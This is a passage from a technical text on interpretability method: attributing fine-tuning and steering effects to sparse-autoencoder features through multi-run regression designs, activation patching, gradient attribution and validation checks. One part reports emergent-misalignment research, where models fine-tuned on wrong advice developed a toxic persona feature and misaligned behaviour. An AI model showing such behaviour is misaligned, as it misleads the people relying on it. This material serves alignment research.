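Attributing a change to a property of the training data requires many training runs. Because every run can start from an exact copy of the base model, only the other inputs to a run need to be randomised: the seed, the order of examples, the choice of examples, and the combination of properties they have.

Suppose the properties of interest are whether the replies refuse, whether they are polite and whether they are short. There are eight combinations. With four runs each, every run drawing its own seed and its own prompts from a common pool, there are 32 fine-tuned models. For feature j in run r, one fits

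τ_jr = β_j0 + β_j1 (refuses) + β_j2 (polite) + β_j3 (short) + e_jr,

where each property is 1 or 0. The coefficient β_j1 is the average effect of training on refusals, with politeness and length balanced. The constant β_j0 captures what any fine-tuning of this kind does. Interactions need extra terms, for instance if refusals change a feature only when they are polite.

The runs are now the sample. If a feature's effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, and averaging over 400 prompts adds an error of 0.05 to each run, the standard error of β_j1 is

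√[(0.3² + 0.05²)/16 + (0.3² + 0.05²)/16] = 0.108.

Using 100 times as many prompts lowers the standard error only to 0.106, while doubling the number of runs lowers it to 0.076. With 32 runs, an effect would have to be about 0.5 to pass the Bonferroni cutoff for 16,384 features, and somewhat larger because the variation between runs is estimated from so few of them. A sensible approach would be to use half the runs to choose a few dozen features and the other half to test them.

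Varying the share of refusals from run to run, instead of using all or none, would also help identify targets. The theorems on sparse interventions require interventions that act on the same features in different proportions, which repeated training on one dataset may not provide. Even 32 runs would support only a model with a few latent variables.

The persona study comes close to this design. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, and write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned a model on each set, with three seeds. The comparison between correct and wrong answers is nearly matched because the questions are the same. The same features rose consistently across areas.

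They also mixed correct and wrong answers in different proportions. The toxic persona feature rose when only 5 per cent of the data was wrong, whereas misaligned behaviour first appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. This dependence on the proportion of wrong answers makes it much harder to attribute the rise to chance in a single run. Other work also suggests that the effects of training are repeatable. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), earlier studies found that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two reinforcement-learning runs with different seeds shared 60.5 per cent of their updated weights, against 36.7 per cent expected by chance.

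The persona study didn't vary style independently of correctness. Many of the obviously wrong answers were cartoonish, and in models trained on them, sarcasm features rose more and answers were more absurd than in models trained on subtly wrong advice. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recommends matched harmless controls for future work, and the right control here would be correct advice in a sarcastic tone. If training on that advice raised the sarcasm features just as much, the rise would come from the data's tone rather than its errors.

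## Checking whether the changed features explain the changed behaviour

A feature effect is evidence only that the intervention changed the feature. If fine-tuning raises a sarcasm feature and the model becomes more sarcastic, the change in the feature may not have caused the change in behaviour. Another experiment is needed to show that the feature is a mediator, meaning that the intervention changes the behaviour by changing the feature.

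Suppose a steering vector changes three features, and the model's tendency to refuse is a score to which each feature contributes in proportion to its reading:

| Feature | Change in reading | Effect on the score per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Apology | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

Formality changes the most but doesn't contribute to the increase in the score. It would still predict the score well across a mixture of steered and unsteered runs, because the vector raises both formality and the score. If we keep the vector but return formality to its original value, the score is still 2.5 higher than without the vector. If we return refusal to its original value instead, the increase drops to 0.5.

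In symbols, let Y(t, z) be the behaviour with the intervention present (t = 1) or absent (t = 0) when the experimenter sets the feature to z. Let z₁ and z₀ be the feature's own values with and without the intervention. There are two ways to measure what the feature contributes:

undoing its change: Y(1, z₁) − Y(1, z₀)

adding its change alone: Y(0, z₁) − Y(0, z₀)

Both give the same answer in the table because the contributions are additive. Interpretability researchers call this kind of experiment activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter copies an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run and checks whether the answer shifts towards "Paris". To study steering, the experimenter would copy activations between two runs of the same prompt,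 one with the steering vector and one without.

A feature can mediate the changed behaviour without being a target of the intervention. If an intervention changes a refusal feature at layer 16, this change raises an apology feature at layer 20, and the output depends only on the apology feature, then undoing either change removes the whole effect. Each feature therefore accounts for 100 per cent of the effect, even though the apology feature changed only because the refusal feature did.

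### Intervention attribution

Patching thousands of features one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate the result from gradients. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen call the estimate intervention attribution. Let H be the activations at every token after the first, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) the edit that the intervention makes. Then

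α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)].

As with feature readings, one backward pass per prompt gives the gradient ∇F(H), which can be reused for every feature. Steering along feature j adds εd_j at the last token of every prompt, where d_j is the feature's dictionary direction. Ablating the feature, meaning setting it to zero, subtracts z_j d_j at each token, so the size of the edit depends on how strongly the feature fired there.

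The same formula can link a measured feature change to behaviour. If an intervention changes feature j by Δz_j, the attribution of that change is

E[Δz_j (d_j · ∇F)],

which weights the change on each prompt by the output's sensitivity to the feature there. Multiplying the two averages would not be enough. Suppose a feature rises by 2 on half of the prompts, where the output ignores it, and stays the same on the other half, where the sensitivity is 1. The average change times the average sensitivity is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, but the feature contributed nothing on any prompt.

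### Why observational scores cannot determine it

Researchers often select features by observational scores, such as the correlation between a feature and a behaviour, the difference in the feature's mean reading between two kinds of prompt, or its weight in a probe. Guo and colleagues proved that such scores don't generally determine the attribution.

It can be impossible to tell even the sign of an edit's effect from scores calculated on observed prompts. Suppose two prompts have activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and outputs 0 and 1. The function F(x) = x₁ + tx₂ fits these data for any t, because x₂ is zero on both prompts. An edit of (0, 1) changes the output by t, which could be large, zero or negative, but every score calculated from the two prompts is the same whatever t is. The same problem arises with more prompts whenever the average edit is not a linear combination of differences between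 the observed activations.

In their experiments, a typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside those combinations. This is unsurprising because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, which can cover at most ten of an activation's hundreds or thousands of dimensions. This result doesn't show that the problem would persist with millions of prompts. But even with more data, an association could still differ from the effect of an edit for other reasons.

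### Three sources of the gap

To compare the two on the same scale, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe, here a regression of the output on the dot product between the last token's activation and the feature's direction. Multiplying its slope by the average change that an edit makes to this dot product gives the probe-implied change, ρ. The gap between ρ and the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

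ρ − α = s + c − e

The term s, the Stein residual, arises when the output is a curved function of the activation. Suppose the dot product is always −1 or 1 and the output is its cube. The regression line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. For an edit of 1, ρ is 1 and α is 3, so s is −2.

The omitted-variable term, c, arises when a feature's coefficient in the probe includes the effect of something that accompanies the feature. If two features always have the same value and only one affects the output, a regression on the other still has a slope of 1. It predicts that raising the inactive feature by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is zero. Formality in the opening table would produce this error in a probe. The term also covers edits at tokens that the probe doesn't read.

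The edit-gradient covariance, e, arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the output is more sensitive to the feature. Suppose a feature is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is a quarter of the feature's square. Ablation changes the feature by 0 on the first half and −2 on the second, where the output's slope is 0 and 1. The product of edit and slope is therefore 0 or −2, and α is the average, −1. The regression slope is 0.5 and the average edit is −1, so ρ is their product, −0.5. The whole gap between α and ρ comes from e, which is −0.5.

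The ablation in this last example lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts, so its average effect is −0.5. The probe's estimate is correct, and the attribution estimate is twice the true effect. A gap between the two estimates doesn't show which one is more accurate, so both have to be tested against real interventions.

### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE for each. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to measure effects, and compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. For features selected by a statistical importance test, the attribution of a unit push was typically 3 to 5 per cent of the size of the probe's slope.

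When they steered slightly along 380 directions with large slopes, the attribution had the right sign every time and almost exactly the right size. The probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. This test mainly checks the calculations, since a gradient has to be accurate for small enough steps, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1 per cent.

Ablating single features is a harder test because the edits are larger. The errors in the table are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability:

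| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Mean error, gradient | Mean error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The gradient predicted the direction of an effect correctly 91 to 97 per cent of the time. Its predictions of size correlated with the real effects at over 0.9 in GPT-2 and Llama, but only at about 0.6 in the two Gemma models.

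The probe scores only 17 to 35 per cent, worse than guessing, partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, where many features never fire. Probes that averaged over the prompt's tokens almost always predicted a change, but in three of the four models the sign still disagreed with the attribution for roughly a third to a half of the features. Gradients therefore do have an advantage, but it is smaller than it appears in the table.

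In the "Turkish" example from Gemma-2-9B, ablating the top-ranked feature produced a change of only 0.015 standard deviations, while ablating the 23rd produced a change of 0.201, even though the first ablation removed a piece of the activation four times as long. The changes predicted from the gradient were close to these, at 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements wrongly. They ranked 16,384 features twice, once by alignment with a truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's output was to each feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Ablating 16 features that ranked high in both flipped the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements, compared with 6 per cent for 16 features that ranked high only for probe alignment.

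However, they also chose 16 features by combining alignment with how strongly each feature fired, without using gradients, and these flipped 17.6 per cent. Observational data can therefore help find useful features. The result also fits the attribution formula, which depends on both sensitivity and the size of the edit, because their gradient ranking used only sensitivity.

### Where first-order estimates fail

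Attribution assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. When Guo and colleagues pushed the selected features by as much as their highest observed reading, the attribution was wrong by more than half for 4 to 24 per cent of them, depending on the model. At five times that push, the share rose to 65 to 74 per cent. Attribution found the feature with the largest steering effect in all 28 combinations of model and task when the push was small, but in only 5 when it was largest. Random choice would succeed in about 3.

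In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose a check that adds the next term of the Taylor series. Suppose a feature change of δ alters the output by δ − 0.4δ². The first-order estimate is δ, and the omitted term is 0.4δ times as large.

| Feature change δ | First-order estimate | Actual change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

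When the ratio is near 1, the estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. Calculating the extra term takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, so they suggest screening everything with first-order estimates and correcting only the suspect ones. The term has to include the rest of the network, because most of the error comes from how later layers respond, not from the edited component. They left the added complications of SAE features to future work.

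Contributions also may not add up when several features change together. For the prompt about Turkey, the first-order estimates for ten features summed to 0.479, but ablating all ten together changed the log-probability by 0.381. Attribution is therefore a good way to choose a few dozen features to test, but the test should change them all at once, each by the amount the intervention changed it.

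### Removing one feature in different contexts

A feature can affect the output on every prompt, but in different ways. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this with three SAEs of about 65,000 features each, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each context, they rebuilt the activation from the SAE's features, with and without the one being tested, and ran both versions through the remaining layers. The difference in output scores was the feature's effect in that context. They then tested whether each feature's effects across contexts formed a simple shape.

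Value-like features carry fixed information, such as a city's country, while pointer-like features support an operation on whatever is in the prompt. In a copying task, a pointer-like feature may help the model repeat "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Removing that feature would lower the score of "apple" in the first prompt and of "car" in the second.

Only 3 of 239 pointer-like cases and 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data had effects that kept pointing in one direction. About a fifth of the value-like features had effects confined to a few directions, while most pointer-like features had scattered effects or no shape that the tests could identify. These counts depend on strict thresholds and on at most 64 contexts per feature, and most of the features received no clear label. Still, the counts are consistent with Duan's finding that steering effects in the same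 model varied widely between passages.

Features can matter to a behaviour even when their effects are scattered. In a task where the model had to learn made-up labels from the prompt, ablating nine pointer-like features together reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Ablating nine other features that were about as active left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Tracking the score of one fixed word could have missed this, because the right word differed between prompts. A mediation test should therefore measure the behaviour itself, such as whether the model refuses or copies correctly.

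### A checking procedure

Suppose an analysis has produced a set S of features that seem to explain why a steered or fine-tuned model behaves differently. The first check is to repeat the measurements on prompts that were not used to choose S. If the feature changes disappear, they were probably due to chance. If the changes recur but the attributions do not, the features may have mattered only for the original prompts. Tiwari and colleagues ran this check and found that features that ranked high on both lists flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, against 8.5 per cent for features that ranked high only on the probe's list. The features on both lists still had the larger effect, but the gap was narrower than in the main result.

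The next step is to repeat the analysis with another dictionary. Individual features may not match, since one dictionary can split what another combines, so it is better to compare the total change that each analysis attributes:

u = Σ Δz_j d_j, summed over the features in S.

If the two totals are similar and affect behaviour similarly, the different lists describe the same change. If they differ, the explanation depends on the dictionary. The change along the original u may still matter, though, and the next test can show whether it does.

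The third check is to undo the attributed changes. One runs the altered model, subtracts u from its activations and measures how much of the original behaviour returns:

share undone = (B₁ − B_undone) / (B₁ − B₀),

where B₀ and B₁ are the behaviour before and after the intervention. If steering raises the refusal rate from 20 to 80 per cent and subtracting u lowers it to 35, the share is 45/60, or 75 per cent. Subtracting u from the activation itself, instead of replacing the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, keeps the dictionary's errors out of the comparison.

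If little of the original behaviour returns, the features in S may be irrelevant. Undoing the changes in all of the dictionary's features helps to identify the reason. If this restores the original behaviour, features outside S were responsible or were able to take over. If it doesn't, the cause may be the part of the change that the dictionary missed. In a fine-tuned model, altered weights in later layers may also maintain the changed behaviour whatever happens at this layer.

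The fourth check is to add u to the original model's activations without the rest of the intervention. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a related test in which the base model receives a component's activations from its fine-tuned version on the same input. The score is the share of the behavioural gap that this closes, averaged over prompts. Averaging shares can mislead when some gaps are tiny. If the patch produces gains of 1 and 0.2 on two prompts with gaps of 2 and 0.1, the shares are 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125 per cent. Dividing the total gain by the total gap is more sensible and gives 57 per cent.

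If adding u to the original model has no effect, although subtracting it from the fine-tuned model removed the behaviour, the features are necessary but not sufficient. They may also need other features to change, or the fine-tuned model's later layers. If adding u produces the behaviour, the original model could already respond to those directions. As Barez and colleagues point out, a feature that seems absent from the original model may still correspond to a representation that can steer it.

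Checks three and four can disagree when features compensate for one another. Suppose an intervention raises features A and B from 0 to 1. In one model, either feature is enough to cause refusal, and in another, refusal requires both:

| Experiment | Either is enough | Both are required |
|---|---|---|
| Undo A | still refuses | stops refusing |
| Undo A and B | stops refusing | stops refusing |
| Add A alone | refuses | does not refuse |
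| Add A and B | refuses | refuses |

An experimenter who undid features only one at a time would conclude that neither matters in the first model. Gradients can fail in the same way. If refusal is the smaller of 1 and A + B, its gradient is zero in the altered model, because a small decrease in either feature changes nothing. If refusal is A × B, its gradient is zero in the original model, where both features are 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over points between the two models, which gives each feature half the credit in both cases.

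Compensation is common in language models and is called self-repair. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), earlier studies found backup attention heads that take over when others are removed. The paper argues that some apparent repair is instead opposition between components that already exists in the intact model. Either way, testing one feature at a time can understate its role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses this by removing the main components first and then looking for others that have become important. For features, this would mean undoing S and repeating the attribution.

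The fifth check is to repeat the undoing and adding with random features. These must match the original features in more than number, because most features are inactive on any given token, so ablating 16 random ones may hardly change the activation. Tiwari and colleagues matched only the number, and ablating their random sets barely changed the output, so their figure of 1 per cent for random features is a weak comparison. Hoang and colleagues did better by matching how often and how strongly the features fired. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), which studies a vision model, matched the size and position of the whole edit. If random edits of equal size change the behaviour as much as u does, the result reflects general disruption rather than these particular features.

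The last check is to run the whole procedure on a case with a known answer. For example, one could add known amounts of ten features to a model's activations, five that strongly affect the output and five that barely affect it. The analysis should identify all ten as changed but attribute the change in behaviour only to the five with strong effects. It should also find no changed features when none were added. If it misses features that were added, its failure to find a feature in a real case is weak evidence that the feature did not change. If it attributes the behaviour to features that barely affect the output, its attributions in real cases are doubtful too.

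Planted tests also catch errors in the code. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* used a small artificial model with known features and found that one feature had been matched to a dictionary direction pointing the opposite way. Steering along that direction had a measured effect of exactly zero, which looked like proof that the feature did nothing. Some planted features should come from a second dictionary or a probe, because features planted along the dictionary's own directions are the easiest to find.
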